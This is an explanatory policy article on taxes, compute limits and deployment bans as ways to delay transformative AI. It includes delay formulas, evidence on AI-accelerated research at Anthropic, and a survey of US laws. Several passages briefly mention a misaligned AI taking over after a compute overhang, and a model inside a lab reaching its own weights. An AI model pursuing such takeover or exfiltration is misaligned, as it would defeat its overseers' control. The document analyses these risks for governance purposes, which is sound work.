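# Regulation to delay transformative AI: taxes, limits on deployment and the difficulty of slowing capability development

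## What regulation can delay: the use of AI and the growth of its abilities

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. A government that wants to delay it can restrict deployment, the use of trained systems, for example by keeping AI out of certain jobs. It can also restrict capability development, the research and training that extend what the most capable systems can do. Researchers and campaigners have proposed taxes, caps, licences and waiting periods for both purposes, and people who speak of "delaying AI" often don't say which they mean.

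In December 2022, Matthew Barnett, who had built a model to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, explained in *Updating my AI timelines* why he now expected it sooner. He still thought other people underrated the delays that regulation would cause, but he had become less sure how long those delays would last and cut his estimate from 20 years to between 3 and 10. A commenter replied that regulation would do a lot to postpone the broad deployment of transformative AI but very little to postpone the time at which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The commenter thought the catastrophe might come while most of the economy still ran on human labour, even if existing AI could in theory automate that work.

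Another participant found this surprising, since a tax on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do much of the computing for AI) should delay everything. The commenter then narrowed the claim to rules against broad deployment and the replacement of jobs. The commenter agreed that rules slowing the development of dangerous systems would postpone the danger, but expected these to be "much harder to make happen". Nobody in the thread offered evidence on that point, which is about politics as much as technology.

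### Two dates

The commenter's argument follows from Barnett's definition of transformative AI. He dated it to the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or to an event of comparable significance. He measured the growth from a previous peak so that a rebound after a slump would not count. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades; at 30% it would double in under three years. Growth that fast is only possible if firms across the economy use AI, so his definition depends mainly on how widely AI is used. In the same post he wrote that AI could probably be highly competent, general and dangerous well before it could produce such growth. By his account, a law could therefore delay transformative AI by several years without delaying the onset of danger.

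Barnett's forecast dates all refer to economic growth. His model gave a median of 2037, while his overall median was 2047, which allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that his whole analysis was wrong. Setting those aside, he leaned weakly towards a date before 2039. Regulation explains part of the gap between 2039 and 2047, but he did not say how much.

Suppose that a developer finishes a model in year X that can do most office work, but the law keeps it out of offices until year X+8. Year X is the capability date and year X+8 is the deployment date. Office workers keep their jobs for those eight years. Labour substitution, the use of AI to do work that people were paid to do, begins on a large scale only at the deployment date, as do most of the gains in output.

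Meanwhile, the model is on the developer's servers, where the developer's engineers can use it and a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group may try to steal it. If it can help someone design a pathogen or break into computer networks, or if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend, the danger can begin in year X. The timing of loss of control and misuse for weapons therefore depends mostly on the capability date.

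Access to the model also matters. A ban on selling it to anyone would keep it from an amateur, though perhaps not from a state. A ban on its use only in offices might not stop the amateur, who could still use it at home. Some forms of lost control also require wide use, such as many firms gradually handing management decisions to AI systems.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar view by considering enforcement. They expect any regime for the most advanced AI to include rules on deployment, but argue that such rules cannot protect against the most severe risks on their own. Regulators would struggle to find every copy of a leaked or stolen model, because a single copy runs on relatively little hardware. Harm can also spread far beyond the place where the model runs. For example, a design for a pathogen is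 easy to pass on once it exists. They add that use inside an AI company may be more dangerous than use by customers if the company neglects security, because a model there may have easier access to private code and data, including its own weights (the numbers set during training that make up the model). The argument is based on how the technology works and has few observed cases to support it, but it does not depend on any particular forecast.

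There are also reasons to expect a gap between the dates without any new law. Issue #7 of Van der Merwe and Stafforini's newsletter *Future Matters* summarised the economist Eli Dourado's argument that growth in large sectors such as housing, energy, transportation and health has been slow primarily because of regulation, litigation and public opposition. Better AI does not remove these obstacles, so capabilities could advance impressively while the economy changed much less. If he is right, some of the delay that Barnett expected from regulation would come from building codes and medical licensing rules that legislators wrote without AI in mind.

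The capability date constrains the deployment date more than the reverse. If a rule on development moves the capability date from X to X+3, nobody can use the model in offices before X+3. A deployment ban with a fixed end in year X+8 would still end then, but a ban that runs for eight years from the model's completion would now end in X+11. Moving the deployment date does not automatically affect the capability date, but may have an indirect effect, because developers fund research partly from customer revenue.

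### The terms

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations or chip-hours. In training, a developer runs a model over very large amounts of data and adjusts its weights until it performs well. Developers also run many smaller experiments to learn which methods work. Research compute is all the compute a developer uses for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a question or a piece of software.

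External deployment serves customers, through a chatbot or as a component of another firm's product. Internal deployment serves the developer, for instance when its engineers have the model write code for the next one. Both consist of inference and may use the same chips, but they benefit different parties, and many proposed rules apply to only one of them.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute yield a more capable model. Effective compute combines it with the hardware:

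effective compute = physical compute × gain from algorithmic progress

If a developer doubles its chips in one year and also finds methods that get twice as much out of each operation, its effective compute grows fourfold. If the law had frozen its stock of chips, its effective compute would still have doubled. A rule on hardware therefore directly limits only one of the two factors, and participants in the thread under Barnett's post could think of few ways to slow improvements in methods: less open publication, better security, a pause on research into alarming models, and changes to immigration policy. One of them pointed out that experiments need hardware too, so strict limits on chips would also slow the search for better methods.

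In public finance, a tax base is what a government taxes. For AI it could be chips, electricity, training runs, or tokens, the small units of text or data that a model processes. A Pigouvian tax is set equal to the harm that an activity does to others. If smoke from each tonne of steel does 10 dollars of damage to the neighbours, the steelmaker pays 10 dollars a tonne and then decides how much steel is still worth making. A tax meant to delay AI by a given number of years is instead set at the rate expected to produce that delay, which may differ from the Pigouvian rate.

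### From the chip factory to the product

Governments can regulate every step in making and using AI. A company designs a chip, a specialised factory makes it, and the owner of a data centre installs it alongside thousands of others with the necessary power, cooling and networking. A developer, which often rents the data centre from a cloud company, uses the chips for experiments and training. The developer then uses the finished model internally, provides it to customers, or does both.

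| Step | What happens | Example of a rule | Date it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Firms design and produce AI chips | A tax on chips or a cap on production | Both, because training and customer service need chips |
| Data centre | Operators connect the chips and often rent them out | A duty to report very large users | Neither by itself, but it helps regulators enforce other rules |
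| Experiments and training | A developer produces a more capable model | A licence, or a ceiling on compute per training run | The capability date, and usually the deployment date with it |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff use the model | A safety test before staff may use it | Possibly the capability date of the next model |
| External deployment | The developer sells access or publishes the weights | A waiting period before release, or a tax on tokens | The deployment date |
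| Use | Firms and individuals put the model to work | A ban on AI in certain jobs | The deployment date |

The early steps are attractive to regulators because so few firms carry them out. Sastry and colleagues reported in early 2024 that one company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and that it relied on lithography machines from one supplier, ASML. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. These figures are now more than two years old, but whatever the current shares, chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.

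PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, a guide from a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, ranks rules by how early they apply in the development and use of AI. In PauseAI's view, rules on use offer the least protection because they depend on the good behaviour of potentially millions of people. Rules on deployment depend on far fewer developers, but still permit dangerous training runs, which can lead to leaks and laboratory accidents. Rules on training prevent dangerous models from being built if developers comply. Limits on hardware and on the publication of new methods make the rules difficult to break.

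This account of protection is fairly convincing, but it leaves out the drawbacks of each kind of rule. Early rules cannot precisely target dangerous uses, because nobody at the factory knows whether a given chip will help train a dangerous model or read medical scans. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference, which implies that a tax on every AI chip would fall heavily on ordinary services even if it were meant only to slow training. One participant in the 2022 thread guessed that a worldwide tax of 100% on AI chips would cause a delay of only months, and another warned that chip designers would sell to countries without the tax.

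### Why some people want delay and others oppose it

In 2022 many people who feared a catastrophe from AI did not regard slowing it down as a serious option. Katja Grace argued that they should in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published later in the same month as Barnett's post. She wrote that people in her field had tackled the enormous difficulties of making AI safe with enthusiasm, yet treated the difficulties of slowing it down as a reason not to try. She said she had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI down, but thought that the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved proper thought. The kinds of slowing she meant all concern capability development: a general reduction in the speed of progress, a shift of effort towards less risky work, or a halt to some categories of work until researchers could be confident of their safety.

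Grace's main evidence was that societies often hold back valuable technologies. She noted that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list also includes human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear energy and fracking. She offered the list as guesses, and it mixes limits on research (cloning) with limits on use (nuclear energy). It is good evidence against the idea that economic incentives always prevail, but weaker evidence about which kind of limit would hold for AI, which is software and can be copied for almost nothing.

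Other people want delay for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Barnett (2022) discussed whether people worried about AI risk should ally with artists campaigning against image generators. A commenter, c.trout, explained that the artists wanted developers to ask permission or pay before training on their work, and added that the kinds of lives a society makes available to its members are a question for democratic politics. For someone who holds that view, the date that matters is when AI is deployed, and eight more years of paid office work are worth having however far AI's abilities advance in the laboratory.

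The opponents of delay are just as varied. Some are mainly concerned about lost benefits. Grace acknowledged that if advanced AI would greatly extend lives, delaying it means that some people now alive will die without that benefit, and that AI might also reduce other risks to humanity. Others expect delay to make AI more dangerous. Grace cited an objection from the writer Scott Alexander that a slowdown would mostly restrain the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless developers would build advanced AI first. In a comment on Barnett's post about the artists, Noosphere89 quoted the researcher Rohin Shah's argument that hardware and methods keep improving during a restriction, so a misaligned AI that appears afterwards could take over more easily. This build-up is usually called an overhang.

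Another objection is that licences would shut out competitors, concentrate control of AI in a few hands, and let large firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Sastry and colleagues, who broadly favour governing AI through compute, record this worry. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) goes further and doubts that mandatory standards for developing and deploying models would help even if AI becomes powerful enough to threaten catastrophe. Barnett's criticism of the artists' campaign was narrower. He thought its strategy for delaying AI was badly targeted, and he asked people not to adopt a hasty measure because it seemed better than nothing. He has since moved further from the advocates of delay. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he disagrees with most of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do good on the basis of evidence, about whether to slow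 AI development.

The objections about a race and an overhang apply mainly to limits on development. The loss of benefits is an objection to limits on both development and use, but it is most visible under a limit on use, where the helpful system already exists and the law keeps people from it. Even someone concerned only with catastrophe has reason to dislike a limit on use, since society gives up the benefits for eight years while the dangerous model remains in the laboratory.

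## Estimating how many months a restriction buys

Whether a delay is worth such costs depends partly on how long it lasts. Participants in the thread under Barnett's post disagreed about this but did not calculate it. One guessed that a 100% chip tax would delay AI by only months. Another saw a chance of more than 10% that governments would one day impose controls severe enough to cut the largest developers' effective compute by over 99%. A short formula gives how long each measure would delay AI.

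### A single cut

Suppose that a developer's effective compute grows by a factor G every year, so that after t years it has G^t times as much as today. A rule then reduces its physical compute to a fraction f of what it would otherwise have had, and holds it to that fraction from then on. If methods improve as before, effective compute falls to the same fraction of its old path. The developer still reaches every level that it would have reached, but later, and the extra time is however long growth at the rate G takes to make up for the cut:

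delay in years = ln(1/f) / ln(G)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. G is 5 × 3 = 15 if better methods triple the effect of each operation every year, and 30 if they multiply it by six.

A rule that halves compute sets f to 0.5. With G at 15, the delay is 0.69 / 2.71 = 0.26 years, or 3.1 months, and with G at 30 it is 2.4 months. A 99% cut sets f to 0.01, and the delay is then about 20 months with G at 15 and 16 months with G at 30.

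At G = 15, effective compute doubles every 3.1 months, so each halving of a developer's chips delays it by 3.1 months. A 99% cut amounts to between six and seven halvings, so it delays the developer less than seven times as long as a single halving does, even though it leaves a fiftieth as many chips.

The two claims in the thread are compatible. A 100% tax doubles the price of a chip, so a developer with a fixed budget would buy half as many. (Real buyers might cut back more or less, which matters for setting the tax rate.) The participant who expected a delay of only months assumed that effective compute doubles more than once a year, in which case halving it causes a delay of less than 12 months. The 99% cut would cause a delay of 6.6 years if effective compute doubled exactly once a year, but less than two years at G = 15. Someone who assumes the slower growth rate will therefore overestimate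 the delay by a factor of almost four. Another participant replied that a few months would still be quite helpful, which is a fair point if safety researchers or legislators can use the time.

A tax on new chips also takes time to have its full effect, because developers keep the chips they already have. Suppose a developer's stock normally grows fivefold each year and the tax halves its purchases. After the first year, the developer has three times its original stock, which is 60% of what it would have had without the tax. After the second year, it has 52%. With G at 15, the delay is 2.3 months after the first year and slowly approaches the full 3.1 months.

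The fraction f should measure only the compute that produces the capability in question. A developer that lost half its chips might serve fewer customers and leave its largest training run untouched, in which case f for that run would still be 1 and the capability date would hardly move. If the government lifts the rule before the capability date and developers can quickly buy the chips they went without, f returns to 1 and most of the delay disappears.

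### Slower growth instead of a single cut

One participant in the thread noted that a one-off tax shifts the growth curve to the right without making it less steep, and wrote that a longer delay would need a policy that flattens the curve. A cap on compute that rises by only a set percentage a year would do this, as would a tax rate that keeps increasing.

If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, multiplying it by K takes ln(K) / ln(G) years. When physical compute grows 5x a year and methods improve 3x, G is 15 and a thousandfold gain takes 2.6 years. If a rule slows the growth of physical compute to 2x a year, G falls to 6 and the same gain takes 3.9 years, a delay of about 16 months. The delay would be twice as long for a millionfold gain. By contrast, a one-time halving of compute, with G still at 15, delays any capability by 3.1 months, however far away it is.

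| Restriction on physical compute | Delay to a thousandfold gain, methods improving 3x a year | The same, methods improving 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut of 50% | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| Single cut of 99% | 20 months | 16 months |
| Growth of 2x a year instead of 5x | 16 months | 9 months |
| No further growth | 45 months | 22 months |

A limit on growth is milder than a single cut only at the start. If compute can only double each year, then after one year the developer has 40% of the compute it would otherwise have, after two years 16%, and by the time it reaches the thousandfold gain about 3%. A single cut would have to remove 97% of its compute to cause the same 16-month delay. By the end, the growth limit therefore restricts the industry no less than the cut would, but firms have longer to adjust and officials can loosen or tighten it as they learn more.

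The limit on growth is also the wrong measure against a near-term danger. If the dangerous capability needs less than about four times the present effective compute, which an unrestricted developer would reach in about six months, a single halving delays it longer than the limit does.

### How far to trust the growth figures

The delay from a single cut depends on the logarithm of G, so moderate errors in G change it little. If algorithmic progress were 6x a year instead of 3x, G would double but the delay would shrink by only a fifth. If training compute grew 4x a year instead of 5x, a halving would cause a delay of 3.3 months instead of 3.1. The delay from rules that slow growth is more sensitive to these rates. In the table, faster algorithmic progress reduces it from 16 months to 9, because chips then account for a smaller share of growth.

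A more serious problem is that G may not be constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares trends on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted several curves to the historical data, including a straight line and one that steepens over time, and checked how well each predicted held-back results. They found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. They attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have missed this improvement in method.

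The formula also requires that a given amount of effective compute always produces the same capability. This holds well enough for an average over many tasks, but it is less reliable for a single skill, such as finding software flaws, because a developer can quickly improve that skill by training on it directly.

### Better methods also need chips

The calculations so far let methods improve at their usual speed while the developer loses half its hardware or more. That is probably too pessimistic about restrictions. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the work, researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. Researchers who lack compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and compute is of little use to a laboratory that has nothing worth running on it. He uses an equation from the researcher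 Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and by AI. With a compute exponent of 0.45, a developer that doubles its research compute and keeps the same staff makes progress about 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45). If it loses half its research compute, progress slows to 73% of its usual pace. An exponent below 1 makes sense because a laboratory short of chips will drop its least promising experiments first.

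This considerably lengthens the delay from the 50% cut if the cut applies to experiments as well as to the final training run. Algorithmic progress then drops from 3x a year to about 2.2x, G falls from 15 to about 11, and a thousandfold gain comes 7.2 months late instead of 3.1. Larger gains are delayed longer, because the developer loses 3.1 months at the start and then falls a little further behind every month. The delay for a thousandfold gain would be 3.1 months if research compute had no effect on algorithmic progress, and 11.6 months if progress slowed in full proportion to research compute (an exponent of 1).

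The link between research compute and algorithmic progress lengthens the delay even more when a restriction slows compute growth. If compute only doubles each year, research compute is at 40% of its normal level after one year, and Greenblatt's equation then puts algorithmic progress at about two thirds of its usual pace. If this cuts algorithmic progress from 3x to 2x a year, G is 4 and the thousandfold gain takes 5.0 years. That is a delay of 29 months, compared with 16 without the link. The delay may be longer still, because research compute falls further behind each year.

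Researchers chose these exponents for a model and have not measured them experimentally, although Tadepalli says that his main conclusion does not depend on the exact equation. The equation is a poor guide to the effects of extreme measures. It implies that a 99% cut would slow research to an eighth of its normal pace and delay a thousandfold gain by four years, but nobody has observed a leading laboratory working with a hundredth of its chips. Its staff might turn to theory, or to experiments on very small models, and make faster progress than the equation predicts.

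A single discovery might be enough to reach a dangerous capability on chips that developers already own. The date would then depend on when somebody made that discovery. Limits on hardware would make it less likely in any given month, but no formula based on smooth growth could give the length of the delay.

### What AI assistance does to the pace

AI systems now carry out part of the research that improves them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude does at least large parts under close direction. A regulator estimating how long a restriction would delay progress needs to know how much faster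 the work goes, which these figures don't measure.

The best evidence on that comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do. Its researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they examined training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

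In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes researchers who concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based this estimate on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the company's models had climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

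If each point on the index always corresponds to the same multiplication of effective compute, doubling the pace of progress squares G. A developer that makes two years of progress in one year multiplies its effective compute by 15 twice, so G rises from 15 to 225. Any single cut then causes half the delay, provided that it does not change the speed of research. Halving compute delays progress by 1.5 months, and a 99% cut delays it by 10. Over the researchers' range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, halving compute causes a delay of 1.0 to 2.4 months, and a 99% cut causes a delay of 7 to 16 months.

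Rules that slow compute growth lose even more of their effect. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so all of the extra progress has to come from methods, which would need to improve 45-fold a year instead of threefold. Slowing compute growth from 5x to 2x a year would then delay a thousandfold gain by about 3 months, compared with 16 months at the old pace. Nobody has measured a 45-fold improvement in methods, and the figure may mean that the index exaggerates progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the researchers' own reservations that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

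Other choices of data also give lower results. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. That last figure may be more relevant to a national or worldwide restriction, because the law would have to delay all the leading developers and Anthropic may not be typical of them. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published text. METR discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative.

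An official who worked from public models would have erred in the other direction, underestimating the current pace. Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for a released model, Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that the team's figure was higher because it included models the company had not yet released. KSL, in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes the team's view that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

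Forecasters have not done much better. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median probability of 20.5% to a threefold acceleration, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) gave 18%, both assuming that AI had already outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Both groups also thought a marked speed-up in physical compute unlikely, and the evidence from Anthropic so far is consistent with that.

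### Faster staff and faster progress

Reports from staff suggest a much larger effect than the index does. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The evaluators regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speedup does not carry over to the whole company. Greenblatt's equation gives one reason. If research labour became 12 times as productive and research compute stayed the same, progress would speed up by a factor of 12^0.55, or about 3.9. Doubling the pace would require labour to become 3.5 times as productive.

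Controlled measurement is difficult because people no longer want to work without AI. In February 2026, METR (2026) quoted a developer who had avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, for fear that the study would assign them to the group where AI was forbidden. A study that loses such tasks will underestimate the benefit. Self-reports may err the other way. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a survey of 349 technical workers in which the median respondent put the change in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gives reasons to doubt that it was so large. None of these figures can be used as an estimate of G, but they make it hard to believe that AI assistance has no effect.

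The choice of restriction depends partly on how much of the faster pace comes from AI. The evaluators tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Tadepalli thinks the share is below 50%. He argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that this extra compute accounts for part of the acceleration. If research labour and research compute both double, progress also doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by a factor of only 1.46, slightly less than half of the increase. This is consistent with the finding about training compute, since a developer can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow faster.

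Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours regulations such as a limit on research compute, which would undo a good part of the acceleration if he is right. However, his argument starts from what Anthropic had reason to do, and so much of the evaluation is redacted that readers have little data on what it did. The evaluators saw no shortage of experimental compute, or of anything else, that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but they were not confident of this because their view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times.

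Automation also makes research more dependent on hardware, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on chips. When AI does most of the research, a cut in compute reduces both the labour and the experiments, so the exponent on compute in Greenblatt's equation in effect rises from 0.45 towards 1. Progress is then faster than before but easier for a government to slow, as long as the restriction covers the compute that developers use internally and not just the compute they use to serve customers.

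### From a capability to a range of months

To estimate the delay from a real rule, an analyst first picks a particular capability, such as carrying out a month-long attack on computer networks without human help, and then judges how much additional effective compute it requires. One way is to compare the effective compute of earlier models that failed at shorter attacks with that of models that succeeded. The answer will often be uncertain by a factor of ten either way. A waiting period before release needs no such calculation, since the law states how long it lasts.

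Suppose the analyst settles on a hundredfold increase and wants to judge a rule that halves compute for both training and experiments. The next step is to estimate G, and calculating several cases is better than averaging them. Natural choices are the old pace (G = 15) and the doubled pace reported from Anthropic, along with different assumptions about how much improvements in methods depend on chips.

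| Pace of progress before the rule | Dependence of methods on research compute | Delay from halving compute |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the old pace | None | 1.0 month |
| Twice the old pace | None | 1.5 months |
| Old pace | None | 3.1 months |
| Twice the old pace | Partial (exponent 0.45) | 4.3 months |
| Old pace | Partial (exponent 0.45) | 5.9 months |
| Old pace | Full (exponent 1) | 9.0 months |

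An analyst could reasonably tell a legislature that the rule would delay the capability by one to nine months, most likely about four. Four months is the central estimate because Anthropic's recent pace is the best measurement available and experiments need chips, but both the doubling and the exponent are uncertain. The distance to the capability matters less. Under the assumptions that give four months, the delay would be 3.1 months if the capability needed a tenfold increase and 5.4 months if it needed a thousandfold one.

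The analyst would have to repeat the calculation at least every year, since a doubling of the pace within a year can halve the delay from a single cut. The most useful missing number is how much compute each developer devotes to research. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that AI companies track this figure, according to Engadget. A government could require companies to disclose it before deciding on any limit.

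## Which restrictions have become law

The commenter under Barnett's post predicted in 2022 that limits on development would be harder to pass than limits on use. Legislators, governors and voters have since decided on enough measures to test that prediction, at least in the United States. The table covers the main ones up to the end of November 2026, starting with limits on use, followed by data centres, rules for developers and proposals to halt development.

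| Measure | Date | What it restricts | Status | Does it limit training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two California bills on driverless trucks | 2023, 2024 | Heavy trucks with no human on board | Governor vetoed both | No |
| Illinois ban on AI therapy | August 2025 | AI that provides therapy or makes therapeutic decisions | In force | No |
| California's first "No Robo Bosses" bill | October 2025 | AI in nearly all employment decisions | Governor vetoed it | No |
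| AI therapy laws in five more states | April to June 2026 | AI therapy, to varying degrees | In force in four states; Rhode Island's starts in January 2027 | No |
| California SB 947 | September 2026 | Dismissal or discipline by AI alone | Starts in July 2027 | No |
| California SB 951 | September 2026 | Nothing, but employers must disclose layoffs caused by automation | Starts in January 2027 | No |
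| Maine data-centre moratorium | April 2026 | Building of large data centres | Governor vetoed it | Indirectly |
| New York Executive Order 62 | July 2026 | Permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | In force | Indirectly |
| Texas grid pause | August 2026 | Power for data centres of 75 megawatts or more | No public sign of an end by 28 November | Indirectly |
| Texas permit pause | September 2026 | Environmental permits for data centres | Ended in November | Indirectly |
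| 41 local ballot measures | November 2026 | Size, power use or approval of data centres | Voters favoured limits in 40 | Indirectly |
| California SB 1047 | September 2024 | Training and release of the largest models | Governor vetoed it | Yes, through conditions before training |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Nothing, but developers must disclose and report | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Nothing, but developers must disclose and report | Starts in January 2027 | No |
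| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Nothing, but developers must arrange yearly audits | Through the legislature by July, not yet law then | No |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Sale of models that break the rules or pose serious risks | In force | Not expressly |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2026 | No mandatory licence before release | In force | No |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Nothing that a court can enforce | Voluntary | No |
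| Sanders-Casar bill | September 2026 | Development of advanced AI | In committee | Yes |

### Limits on use and on replacing workers

The Illinois law on therapy is among the strictest limits on use. It forbids anyone to provide professional therapy through AI or to let AI make therapeutic decisions, though licensed professionals may still use AI for administration and other support. It took effect when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025. *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025) reports that the legislature passed it almost unanimously, partly in response to news stories about chatbots giving harmful advice. The state's licensing department presented the law as protecting both patients and therapists' jobs (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). The law therefore limits the substitution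 of AI for human labour, but only in one profession.

Nevada adopted a similar restriction on AI therapy in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Vermont bars AI systems from delivering mental health services independently, whereas Tennessee only bars systems that advertise or present themselves as qualified professionals. Most of the states used their existing power to license therapists, so they did not need a new kind of regulation.

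Rules for ordinary workplaces have been harder to enact. In 2025 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney on the use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, he objected that the bill would burden even businesses using harmless tools and did not directly address misuse.

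A narrower bill with the same name, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) compares the two versions. The earlier bill covered virtually all employment decisions, protected contractors as well as employees, and in most cases required employers to give notice before they used a system. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal of employees, and requires notice afterwards. An employer that relies mainly on an automated system must have a person corroborate the result from other information, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If the person cannot do so, the employer may not use the result.

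Neither version would stop an employer from replacing its staff. SB 951, which Newsom signed on the same day, deals with replacement directly but only requires disclosure. When AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff, the employer must list the jobs affected, the functions it is automating and the type of technology, under the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement." A firm could still replace 500 clerks once it had sent the notice, so the office workers in the earlier example would not get an eight-year delay under California law.

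Even these modest laws met opposition. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both bills, while the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed them because of compliance costs and possible penalties. One other measure in the package does reserve some work for people and, like the therapy restrictions, protects a licensed profession. According to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, it prohibits lawyers from handing core tasks such as drafting briefs over to AI entirely.

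California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy driverless trucks. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, supported the bills, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. State officials have still restricted driverless vehicles under existing permit rules. In October 2023 the state's motor vehicle department suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. The suspension took a working AI product off the road, which no new statute on replacing workers has yet done.

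Companion chatbots have attracted more legislation than any other use of AI. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts more than 100 bills on them in the first half of the year, of which 14 became law, in six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human, along with precautions against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists an earlier California bill on AI and children, AB 1064, as vetoed. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot operators to assess risks before release, as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports. Operators do not need anyone's permission to deploy.

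Legislators can also narrow broad limits on use after passing them. Colorado enacted a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and has since narrowed it considerably. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of such laws in 2026, while states adopted narrower laws on insurers, pricing and professional licences.

### Limits on data centres

A limit on building data centres can slow both training and deployment. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first US state to impose one, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered officials to stop issuing discretionary permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that applications the state had already deemed complete could proceed. Hochul's office said the pause would last up to a year while the state wrote environmental standards, but Mondaq's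 *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order does not contain that time limit.

Legislatures have found it harder to impose pauses. New York's legislature passed a bill in June covering data centres as small as 20 megawatts, but it had not gone to the governor when she issued her order. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. The governors of New York and Texas imposed their pauses without their legislatures, which was faster than passing a law but makes the pauses easier for them or their successors to end.

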